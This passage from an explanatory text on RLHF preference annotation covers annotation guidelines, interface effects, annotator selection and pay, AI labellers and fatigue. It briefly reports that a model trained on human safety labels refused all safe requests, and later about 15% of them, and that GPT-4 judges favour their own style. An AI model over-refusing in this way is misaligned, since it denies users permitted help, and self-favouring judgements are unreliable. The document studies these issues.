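where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. A margin of 1 ordinarily gives a loss of 0.31. If $m=1$, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Weak preferences were hard to predict in any case. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the label on 81% of the helpfulness test pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

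Both responses were unsafe in 35% of Llama 2's safety pairs. Annotators need a rule for choosing between two bad responses. In a Brandeis University lecture, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) lists forced choices between two responses with invented facts as a source of noise. After labelling, Meta also excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer response.

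Guidelines also need to specify whether annotators may search the web to check facts, how long they should spend checking, and what to do with a claim they can't verify. The published InstructGPT instructions define truthfulness and give examples, such as correcting a question's false premise instead of answering vaguely, but they don't describe a procedure for looking things up.

### One pair, two correct labels

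Suppose a user asks "Why did the Berlin Wall fall?" and gets two answers. The short one correctly explains, in two sentences, that protests and emigration had weakened the East German government, and that on 9 November 1989 a spokesman wrongly announced that new travel rules applied at once, which drew crowds to the border until the guards opened the gates. The long one covers the same events and adds the Soviet reforms, East Germany's debts and the opening of Hungary's border, but it also falsely claims that Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the guards to open the gates.

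Suppose a long answer covers more of what the user asked about but contains a factual error, while a short answer covers less and has no errors. If a guideline tells annotators to put coverage first and count a factual error as one flaw among others, they should prefer the long answer. If it tells them to reject a response with a false statement in favor of one without, they should prefer the short answer. Two annotators working under these different guidelines can therefore give the same pair opposite labels, even though both followed their instructions correctly.

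The label can also depend on a single qualifier. In InstructGPT's final evaluations, annotators were usually supposed to prefer the more truthful response. The exception was when the other response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A history question is not high-stakes, so the label depends on whether the false claim about Gorbachev makes the long answer only "slightly" less truthful. Without fact-checking, an annotator who doesn't know that the claim is false may choose the long answer under any of these rules, so an accuracy-first guideline can produce the same label as a coverage-first one.

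Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of labels from both guidelines, and every annotator applies the assigned guideline correctly 95% of the time. Half of the pooled labels for the Berlin pair then favour each answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the reward model is trained to score the extra coverage as exactly making up for the false claim, a trade-off that neither guideline contains. With accuracy-first labels alone, the short answer would score 2.9 higher.

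On pairs where the two guidelines conflict, the pooled labels also look like guesswork. Two annotators drawn at random from the pool agree on such a pair half of the time, so the formula that converts agreement into an error rate gives 50%, ten times the true rate of 5%. If the guidelines conflict on 20% of all pairs, 10% of the pooled labels are wrong even with perfect annotators, whichever guideline is used to judge them.

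Developers can end up with labels made under different guidelines without planning to. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions during the InstructGPT project when the instructions proved confusing and as the team better understood what it wanted to measure, so the labels probably reflect several versions of the rules. A developer that stores the guideline version with each label can at least separate the batches later.

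Meta labeled helpfulness and safety separately from the start. On helpfulness pairs where annotators rated one response "significantly better", its safety reward model matched only 65% of the labels, compared with 81% for its helpfulness model. Different guidelines may not fully explain this gap, because the two models were also trained on different prompts.

Comparable instructions from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find in public, but a classroom exercise in Zhao's lecture produces the same kind of split without any factual error. Groups of students write three to five criteria for a good response, then judge two explanations of opportunity cost intended for a high-school student. One explanation is longer and more formal, while the other uses everyday language and the example of a $15 lunch. A group that values completeness could reasonably choose the formal explanation, and a group that cares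 more about the audience could choose the other.

### Measuring the latitude left to annotators

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrowed a concept from legal theory to study this latitude. A judge has discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case, and an annotator is in a similar position. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project called Collective Constitutional AI. For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o judge one principle at a time and decide which response followed it better, or that neither did. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

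- In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other.
- In a conflict, each response has at least one principle in its favour.
- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response.

In a consensus, the principles leave no room for discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call a label that goes against it arbitrary. For an annotator $a$, the arbitrariness is

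$$\text{DA}(a)=\Pr\big(a\text{ chooses against the consensus}\mid\text{consensus, and }a\text{ has a preference}\big).$$

In a conflict, the annotator has to give priority to something. For two principles $c$ and $c'$ that favour different responses, the researchers calculate how often the annotator sides with $c$:

$$\text{PS}_{c>c'}(a)=\Pr\big(a\text{ sides with }c\mid c\text{ and }c'\text{ conflict, and }a\text{ has a preference}\big).$$

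They then fit a priority weight $w_c$ for each principle so that $\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$ predicts these shares. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses.

Principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF. Where the principles agreed, human labels went against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF's overall preferences. In conflicts, HH-RLHF's annotators didn't favor any principle every time, but they gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

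The 28.9% figure measures how far the labels depart from a standard the researchers applied afterwards, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for it. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it largely let crowd workers use their intuitions about helpfulness and harmfulness. The consensus can also rest on just one of the 21 principles, if the other 20 are neutral.

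The result also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When the researchers asked models for an overall preference on the HH-RLHF pairs, GPT-4o contradicted the consensus it had defined less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. Part of the human figure may therefore reflect disagreement with GPT-4o, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

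Buyl and colleagues also tested whether training passes on the annotators' priorities. Two reward models fine-tuned on HH-RLHF ordered 14% and 21% of principle pairs differently from the human annotators. The language models trained with those reward models differed on 71% of pairs for Llama-3 8B and 44% for Mistral-7B, no better than before training. However, the researchers measured a language model's priorities by having it choose between two given responses, and those priorities may differ when it writes its own.

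### How screen layout changes labels

The interface through which annotators read the guidelines and record their answers can affect the labels even if the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts, all with the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. In every layout, each of the same 3,000 tweets received labels from three annotators.

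One layout put both questions on a single screen. Two others put them on consecutive screens, in opposite orders. In the remaining two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, up to 50, then answered the other question for the same tweets.

Kern and colleagues had annotators label tweets for hate speech and offensive language using five different layouts. Annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first. The share labelled offensive ranged from 51.6% with the single screen to 59.0% when annotators went through all their tweets for offensive language first. The researchers also trained classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. For offensive language, classifiers trained on the single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy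 (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the others.

The experiment doesn't show why the labels differed between layouts. Annotators who saw both questions together may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied, or they may have paid more attention to the distinction between the categories. Kern and colleagues note that layout effects are noise if every tweet has one correct label. But if the layouts produce equally valid labels, changing the layout changes the concept being measured.

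The experiment involved single tweets, so it does not show how much layout affects preferences between two responses. But preference interfaces differ in similar ways. InstructGPT's annotators filled in their scores and flags before they ranked the responses, while Llama 2's annotators chose between two responses. Looking for invented facts before ranking could plausibly lead an annotator to give truthfulness more weight.

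### Changing the rules after collection

A developer who changes a guideline also has to decide what to do with the labels already collected. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some annotators, when ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Adding a line to the guidelines can prevent this in future labels, but it doesn't correct the existing ones.

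The number of labels affected by a rule change depends on which rule changes. In OpenAI's training set, annotators rated four responses to each prompt. They classed 513 prompts as calling for a soft refusal, an empathetic response that doesn't provide methods of self-harm. They classed another 2,679 as calling for a hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A new rule for soft refusals would therefore call about 2,000 ratings into question, compared with about 10,700 for hard refusals.

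Developers sometimes discover a gap in the instructions only after training. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on their human safety data, it refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Their instructions asked annotators to collect diverse responses but didn't specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal among the candidate responses. Only a third did, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the result would have been the same even if every rating had been correct.

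Safety comparisons were only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The researchers addressed it by replacing one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal. The model still refused about 15% of safe requests in an evaluation by researchers who knew the policy well.

Their alternative keeps the rules outside the preference labels. They break the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental", and a language model estimates the probability that each one is true. These probabilities $\phi_i$ enter the reward directly:

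$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{RM}}+\sum_i w_i\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ on synthetic examples ranked according to the rules, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. They needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, to tune the prompts for the grading model.

In the human evaluation, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content on 97.3% of the relevant prompts and avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.0% of safe ones, compared with 100% and 84.7% for the model trained on human safety labels. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and refit the weights, but must still retrain the language model. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels also improved safety and reduced unnecessary refusals by 10%. But the method requires qualities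 that a developer can state as simple rules, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as judging an essay.

Developers can also make it easier to change their guidelines later by recording separate ratings for separate qualities. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) selects the safety rules relevant to each pair of responses from a larger pool and combines the scores on those rules into a preference label. A developer who stores these scores could drop a rule and recalculate the labels without asking anyone to read the responses again.

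### Can strict guidelines measure the wrong thing?

Strict rules leave less to judgement, so annotators should agree more often, but they may agree on something users don't care about. Suppose that under a loose guideline, each annotator independently picks the response users prefer 80% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on 68% of pairs. A strict rule that annotators apply correctly 97% of the time raises agreement to 94%. But if the rule favours the response users prefer on only 75% of pairs, only 73.5% of labels will match users' preferences. Voting also helps more under the loose guideline, where a majority of three annotators would match users' preferences about 90% of the time.

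People who write annotation guidelines can be tempted to ask whatever is easiest to answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but found that this required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These are easier to answer, but a response can have none of the listed problems and still cause harm.

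More detailed rules don't necessarily remove annotators' discretion. Buyl and colleagues argue that more specific principles may conflict less only because they apply to fewer response pairs. Annotators would then have to decide more pairs without guidance.

Loose guidelines let each annotator decide what a label means, which produces a mixture of standards that nobody chose and doesn't protect users' preferences. A written rule can also be wrong, but a developer can read it, test it and correct it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when their data was well structured, verified and guided by clear annotation protocols. This is some evidence for clear guidelines, although the paper attributes the improvement to all three factors together. Even its trained annotators kept finding pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context.

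Guidelines that seem clear to annotators can still produce inconsistent labels. All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet the annotators who labeled the project's training data disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

A better test compares the labels with a judgement that doesn't depend on the guidelines. InstructGPT's annotators had to infer what users wanted from other people's prompts. A developer could ask the people who wrote a sample of prompts to choose between the responses, then have annotators label the same pairs under a strict guideline and a loose one. If the strict guideline increases agreement among annotators but not their agreement with the prompt writers, it has standardised the wrong criterion. For questions like the one about the Berlin Wall, a historian's check would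 also show whether the labels favour correct answers.

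## Who should do the labelling?

Even clear guidelines can't give annotators knowledge they lack, such as whether Gorbachev ordered the guards to open the Berlin Wall, so developers also have to decide who should label the data. They can use crowd workers from an open platform, contractors they have screened and trained, subject experts, or the people who wrote the prompts.

Pay varies widely between these groups. Mercor, a US company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, compiled pay data from job sites, which Dagens PS reported in the Swedish business article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn by training AI"). Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, the average AI trainer earns $31, and licensed professionals earn $75 to $200. The table roughly matches these pay bands to the groups.

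| Source | What it can judge | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Tone, fluency, obvious mistakes | $12–25 an hour | Little effort or knowledge; some pass the task to a language model |
| Trained contractors | How well a response follows detailed guidelines | About $31 an hour | They miss errors that only a specialist would see |
| Domain experts | Whether code, a proof or a diagnosis is right | $75–200 an hour | Scarce, and their tastes may differ from those of ordinary users |
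| The product's users | Whether a response met their own need | Almost nothing per label | No quality control; they may not know that an answer is false |

Suppose a comparison takes six minutes. Three crowd workers at $20 an hour cost $6 for a majority label, and one expert at $150 an hour costs $15. If the crowd workers' mistakes are independent, the majority vote corrects many of them, and the labels may be good enough for questions of tone. But if a subtle bug leads 60% of crowd workers to choose the wrong program, the majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time, and adding more workers would make it wrong even more often. The developer needs someone who can see the bug to label such pairs.

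### Screening, training and practice

In a qualification test, candidates label pairs with known answers and must get enough of them right to be admitted. Short tests don't reliably separate good candidates from weak ones. Suppose a good candidate picks the right response 84% of the time and a weak one 70%. On a test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 15, the good candidate passes 91% of the time, but the weak one passes 42% of the time. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 78, they pass about 96% and 5% of the time. Few people will label 100 pairs before they have the job, so a developer can instead treat the first few hundred paid labels as probation, mix in pairs with known answers, and decide afterwards whom to keep.

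Researchers usually supply the known answers used to screen annotators. To choose InstructGPT's training annotators, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' rankings with their own. This method selects competent people when the questions are factual, but on questions of taste it selects people who share the researchers' taste. Screening for consistency can also shift the labels. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, the more consistent annotators gave stricter harm ratings.

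*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the earlier HelpSteer project gave annotators a training course and preliminary assignments, and admitted only those who passed. Staff then reviewed labels by hand and ran automated checks.

Annotators may also improve through practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people for four weeks as they looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again from scratch.

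In the second round, annotators took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6 and felt more certain of their answers. Agreement between them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be luck. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. Markiewicz and colleagues also gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 30 labelled dialogues as examples, then compared the techniques it found in new dialogues with those the annotators had found. The overlap was 0.536 with second-round examples and 0.521 with first-round ones.

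These gains may not reflect greater competence. The dialogues have no correct labels, so the annotators could have become faster and more confident just by settling into a habit. The same 25 people also produced the labels for testing the models, after attending a question-and-answer session that followed the first round. Second-round labels could match the test labels better because both were made after that session. The study gives developers a reason to repeat some items during a project, but it included no preference pairs, so it can't show how much practice improves preference labels.

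### HelpSteer3-Preference: specialists for code, science and languages

NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset labelled by specialist annotators, in March 2025. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The entry requirements for annotators depended on the subject.

| Part | Comparisons | Requirement beyond the general one | Weighted kappa after filtering |
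|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale that didn't allow ties and justified their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Code annotators also checked whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, and multilingual annotators penalised responses in the wrong language.

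The kappas are much higher than those for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both below 0.4, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, they kept the three judgements closest to one another, then dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This filtering raises agreement by itself. If five people chose between two options by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping three matching labels would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but it still raises agreement. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappas to recruitment and quality control as well as to this filtering, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

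Reward models fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model picks the better response. Wang and colleagues report that this is about ten percentage points above the best earlier reward models. The new dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and had longer conversations and newer prompts, so a developer can't tell from the gain how much the specialists contributed. To measure that, someone would have to give the same code pairs to programmers and to generalists and train a reward model on each set of labels.

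The choice of supplier may matter as well. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the first three parts, and most of their judgements were clear preferences for one response. The multilingual annotators, recruited by a company called Translated, were more likely to call one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more decisively, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If training explains the difference, a developer who keeps only strong preferences would be favouring one supplier's data.

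### The expert market in 2026

The business of supplying expert labellers has grown quickly. A PitchBook analyst estimated that it is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (February 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company was then paying its experts more than $1 million a day. By August, Mercor said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

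Pay depends heavily on the field. *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in January 2026, lists up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. According to Dagens PS, Foody told Fast Company that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Most of these numbers come from Mercor, which benefits from the impression of a boom. The Dagens PS article also cites workers elsewhere in the industry who report earning as little as €3 an hour.

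Much of the new work involves writing and grading rather than choosing between two answers. Gold describes experts who consult colleagues in their field, write a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), and then grade a model's responses against it. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give points for asking the child's age and for listing the symptoms that need a doctor. In its advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which offers $50 to $60 an hour, Mercor asks even non-specialists for research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants submit a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment.

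A preference label applies to one pair, but a developer can use a rubric to score any number of responses to the same prompt. An hour of a doctor's time can therefore cover many more responses, but an omission affects all of their scores. If the doctor leaves drug interactions out of the rubric, no response will lose points for ignoring them. Rubrics work less well for matters of taste. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write rubrics for jokes, and Foody told CNN that people's differing views of what is funny made this difficult.

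Experts can also struggle to keep up with the models whose answers they label. Dagens PS describes how the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. If an expert needs days to check a proof, the label is expensive even at a low hourly rate.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

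High pay doesn't ensure careful labels. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per pair can earn more by clicking without reading, and the developer sees only the click. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side chooses how much effort to make and the other is harmed if it makes too little. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) analyses how a developer can base payment on checks when most pairs have no correct label.

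In their model, an annotator gives full attention to a share $\eta$ of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The company can compare the labels with an expert's, or it can slip some pairs in twice and see whether the annotator repeats the earlier choice. The chances of a match are

$$P(\text{matches expert})=\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},\qquad P(\text{matches own earlier label})=\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

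Here $\bar c$ measures how closely an attentive annotator's preferences follow the expert's, and $\delta$ measures how unstable an attentive annotator's choices are. If $\bar c$ is small, because many pairs are close calls or tastes differ, even an attentive annotator often disagrees with the expert, so a mismatch is weak evidence of low effort. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four public datasets, even an ideal expert-based test would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator. A company with the budget to run such a test every week could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

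Suppose an attentive annotator matches the expert on 73% of pairs, so $\bar c=0.46$. If the annotator attends to just 80% of pairs, the match rate drops only to 68%. The company would need about 1,000 expert checks to keep the risks of a false accusation and a missed case at 5% each. If it repeats pairs instead, with $\delta=0.02$, a value Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, the same lapse lowers consistency from 99% to 89%, and about 60 repeats are enough.

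The advantage disappears if attentive people often change their minds. If the participants in the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were fully attentive, their 68% consistency implies a $\delta$ of 0.64, and detecting the same lapse would take nearly 2,000 repeats. The true $\delta$ for ordinary preference pairs may be much smaller, because that test also allowed ties. The case for repeats also depends on people agreeing with their own earlier labels more than with other people's, and Markiewicz and colleagues found that they did (0.44 against about 0.32).

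Repeated pairs also don't expose annotators who follow a lazy rule, such as always picking the longer response. The model assumes every careless label is random, but paying for consistency gives annotators a reason to adopt such a rule. A company would still need some pairs with known answers, including pairs where the shorter response is right.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to base pay on these checks. A bonus contract adds a fixed sum if enough repeats match, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the share that match. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly, because annotators who dislike risk want compensation for the luck involved. With $n$ checks, this shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the bonus contract and like $1/n$ under the linear one. Raising $n$ from 100 to 400 therefore cuts it by a factor of about 2.3 under the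 bonus contract and 4 under the linear one. A single unlucky mismatch can lose an annotator the whole bonus, but it reduces pay only slightly under the linear contract.

These results come from theory and simulation, and real annotators might respond to a simple bonus in ways the model doesn't capture.

### The product's users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The user knows why they asked the question, while a hired annotator has to guess, and the label costs little more than generating a second response. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, add that users know their own subjects better than annotators do. This is true of a programmer who asks about a familiar codebase, but someone who asks for the boiling point of water on Everest because they don't know it may prefer a confident wrong answer.

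A company can't easily test users with prepared questions or ask them to repeat a choice. Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with models of different strength. If people who read carefully prefer the stronger model's response a share $\mu$ of the time, a user with attention $\eta$ will choose it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

When $\mu=0.74$, an attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a careless user picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentive each user is from their choices, and the company discards the least attentive users.

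Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who labelled 50 pairs each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and a coin toss decided the careless ones. They compared DPO training on all the labels with training on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. When the two responses in a pair came from models of different strength, filtering raised the win rate over the starting model by one to six percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. When both responses came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering did not help, although removing the users known to be careless would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

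The simulated users all had the same preferences and differed only in how attentive they were. Real users who prefer the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the company would discard their labels. A user who always picks the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers.

### Language models as annotators

Some supposedly human labels already come from language models without the developer's knowledge. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) describes a study in which workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform summarised research abstracts. The researchers used keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. The task was unusually easy to hand to a model, and they doubted that the rate would hold for other tasks. Newer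 evidence is thinner. Mint reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and that a spokeswoman said the company had caught some doing so. Choosing a response takes one click, so a preference label leaves less evidence of AI use than a summary does. If a worker uses a model undetected, the developer pays human rates for an AI label and can't correct for the model's bias.

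A developer can also use AI labels openly, through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the annotators with a language model and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. Its main attraction is cost. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found RLAIF ten times cheaper than RLHF. The paper also reports how often AI judges matched human labels on about 1,000 pairs per task.

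| Judge | Task | Match when it chooses a response | Match when it scores each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Summaries | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Helpfulness | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Harmlessness | 60.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Summaries | 72.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Helpfulness | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Harmlessness | 55.6% | 79.1% |

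On summaries, these rates are close to or above the 73% at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another in 2020. These judges are old by 2026 standards and newer ones may do better, but noise in the human labels limits how high any judge can score. Agreement also depends heavily on how the developer asks. On harmlessness, GPT-4 did little better than chance when it had to choose between responses, but matched 79% of labels when it scored them separately. He and colleagues could not report a harmlessness result for the Llama 3 models because the prompts triggered the models' safety training, which led to too many invalid judgements.

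*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, makes a stronger case for AI labels. On 300 pairs, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80%, language models agreed with human annotators on about 80% to 90%, and language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. The high agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are correct, because they may make the same mistakes. If two AI judges each match the human label 80% of the time and their disagreements with it are independent, they should agree with each other on 68% of pairs. If they agree on 90%, then when one differs from the human label, the other also does three quarters of the time. On the pairs where both differ, either the humans were wrong or the judges share a bias, and a vote among AI judges can't show which.

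Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it, so a policy trained on GPT-4's labels is rewarded for imitating its style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) lists overconfidence as another error that training can inherit. It concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, but that many systems still need some human supervision. In the tests of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people and language models working together matched verified labels better than either did alone.

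AI labels are probably an improvement for a developer who would otherwise use crowd workers with few checks. Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's labels raised quality over the earliest human datasets, but point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models. Mercor's growth in 2026 suggests that this demand has continued, although much of the spending now goes to difficult problems and rubrics instead of preference labels.

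## Do fatigue and time pressure change the labels?

An annotator who passes every screening test may still judge less carefully in the third hour of work than in the first. Most of the direct evidence comes from other labelling tasks, such as rating search results, sorting tweets by sentiment and describing images. Many of those judgements take seconds, while comparing two long answers can take several minutes. The findings therefore suggest which effects to look for in preference data, but not how large they will be.

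Fatigue differs from drift and satisficing, which can look similar. Fatigue is a decline in performance over a stretch of work, and rest reverses it. Drift is a gradual change in the standard an annotator applies, and it can continue for weeks even if the annotator is well rested. Satisficing means doing just enough for the work to be accepted, which an annotator can do from the first day.

### A working day at Bing

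Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), which studied labels that Microsoft had routinely collected for its search engine Bing. The fatigue analysis used several hundred thousand ratings of web pages. Annotators saw a search query and a page, then rated the page on five levels from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers defined a session as a run of ratings with no break longer than an hour.

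Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour within a session. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each rating took an average of 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Practice could explain the faster ratings, but it wouldn't obviously make consecutive scores more alike. Thomas and colleagues think tired annotators assumed a page was adequate instead of checking it, although they note that the interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

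These annotators had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors checked their work. They earned an hourly wage, so they gained little by rushing. The researchers expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to work fast.

A drift of one point per hour is small compared with the differences between people. After accounting for the number of ratings already given in a session, annotators at the 25th and 75th percentiles still differed by 13 points. Time of day also mattered more than an extra hour of work. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, with the lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. Scores rose during daytime sessions but fell during night-time ones, so a developer can't correct for fatigue by subtracting a point per hour.

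Such shifts affect preference labels less because the annotator sees both responses at once. If tiredness adds three points to each response's score, the difference between them stays the same. Seeing both responses helps less when tiredness pulls the scores closer together. Someone who would give two responses 80 and 50 when fresh might give them 72 and 60 when tired. A developer who keeps only strong preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, would then discard more of the pairs that annotators judged late in a session. An annotator who has stopped checking facts may also choose the wrong response.

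Sometimes the same circumstances affect many annotators at once. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality scores, which normally varied by about 0.1 from day to day, fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. Thomas and colleagues traced the fall to labels from a small number of countries, and the score recovered when they collected new labels. A major religious festival had begun when the score dropped, and many people in most of the worst-affected countries were observing it. The researchers suspect that the annotators were tired or hungry, but could not interview them.

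### Order and position on the screen

Earlier judgements can influence later ones even when annotators aren't tired. In another analysis of more than 300,000 Bing ratings, annotators whose first rating in a session was "perfect" were 47% more likely than usual to give it again later in the session. The increase for "bad" was 9%. This is anchoring, where an early judgement becomes the reference point for later ones. The effect disappeared after about ten ratings. Annotators received queries and pages in random order, so runs of similar pages probably don't explain the effect.

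In the Bing experiment closest to preference labelling, 1,000 untrained annotators compared two pages of search results. The pages were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green one that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Experienced annotators, who gave over 50,000 judgements on about 5,000 other pairs, favoured the left-hand page by only about 2%.

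A developer can keep this bias from favouring either model by showing each model's responses equally often on the left and right, though the position effect still adds noise to the labels. If the newer model always appeared on the left, some of its apparent advantage would come from the screen layout.

### Falling agreement over a longer project

Changes over weeks can be much larger than those within a day. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of three students, all native speakers, who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, labelling each one positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

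Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This measure corrects for the agreement expected if every label were equally likely to be chosen by chance. With five labels, the fall corresponds to a drop in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%.

The students also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds between labels in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Neither the length of a tweet nor the software's confidence that it was in Setswana made much difference to agreement.

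The time between the first and last student's labels on the same tweet was a much better predictor.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

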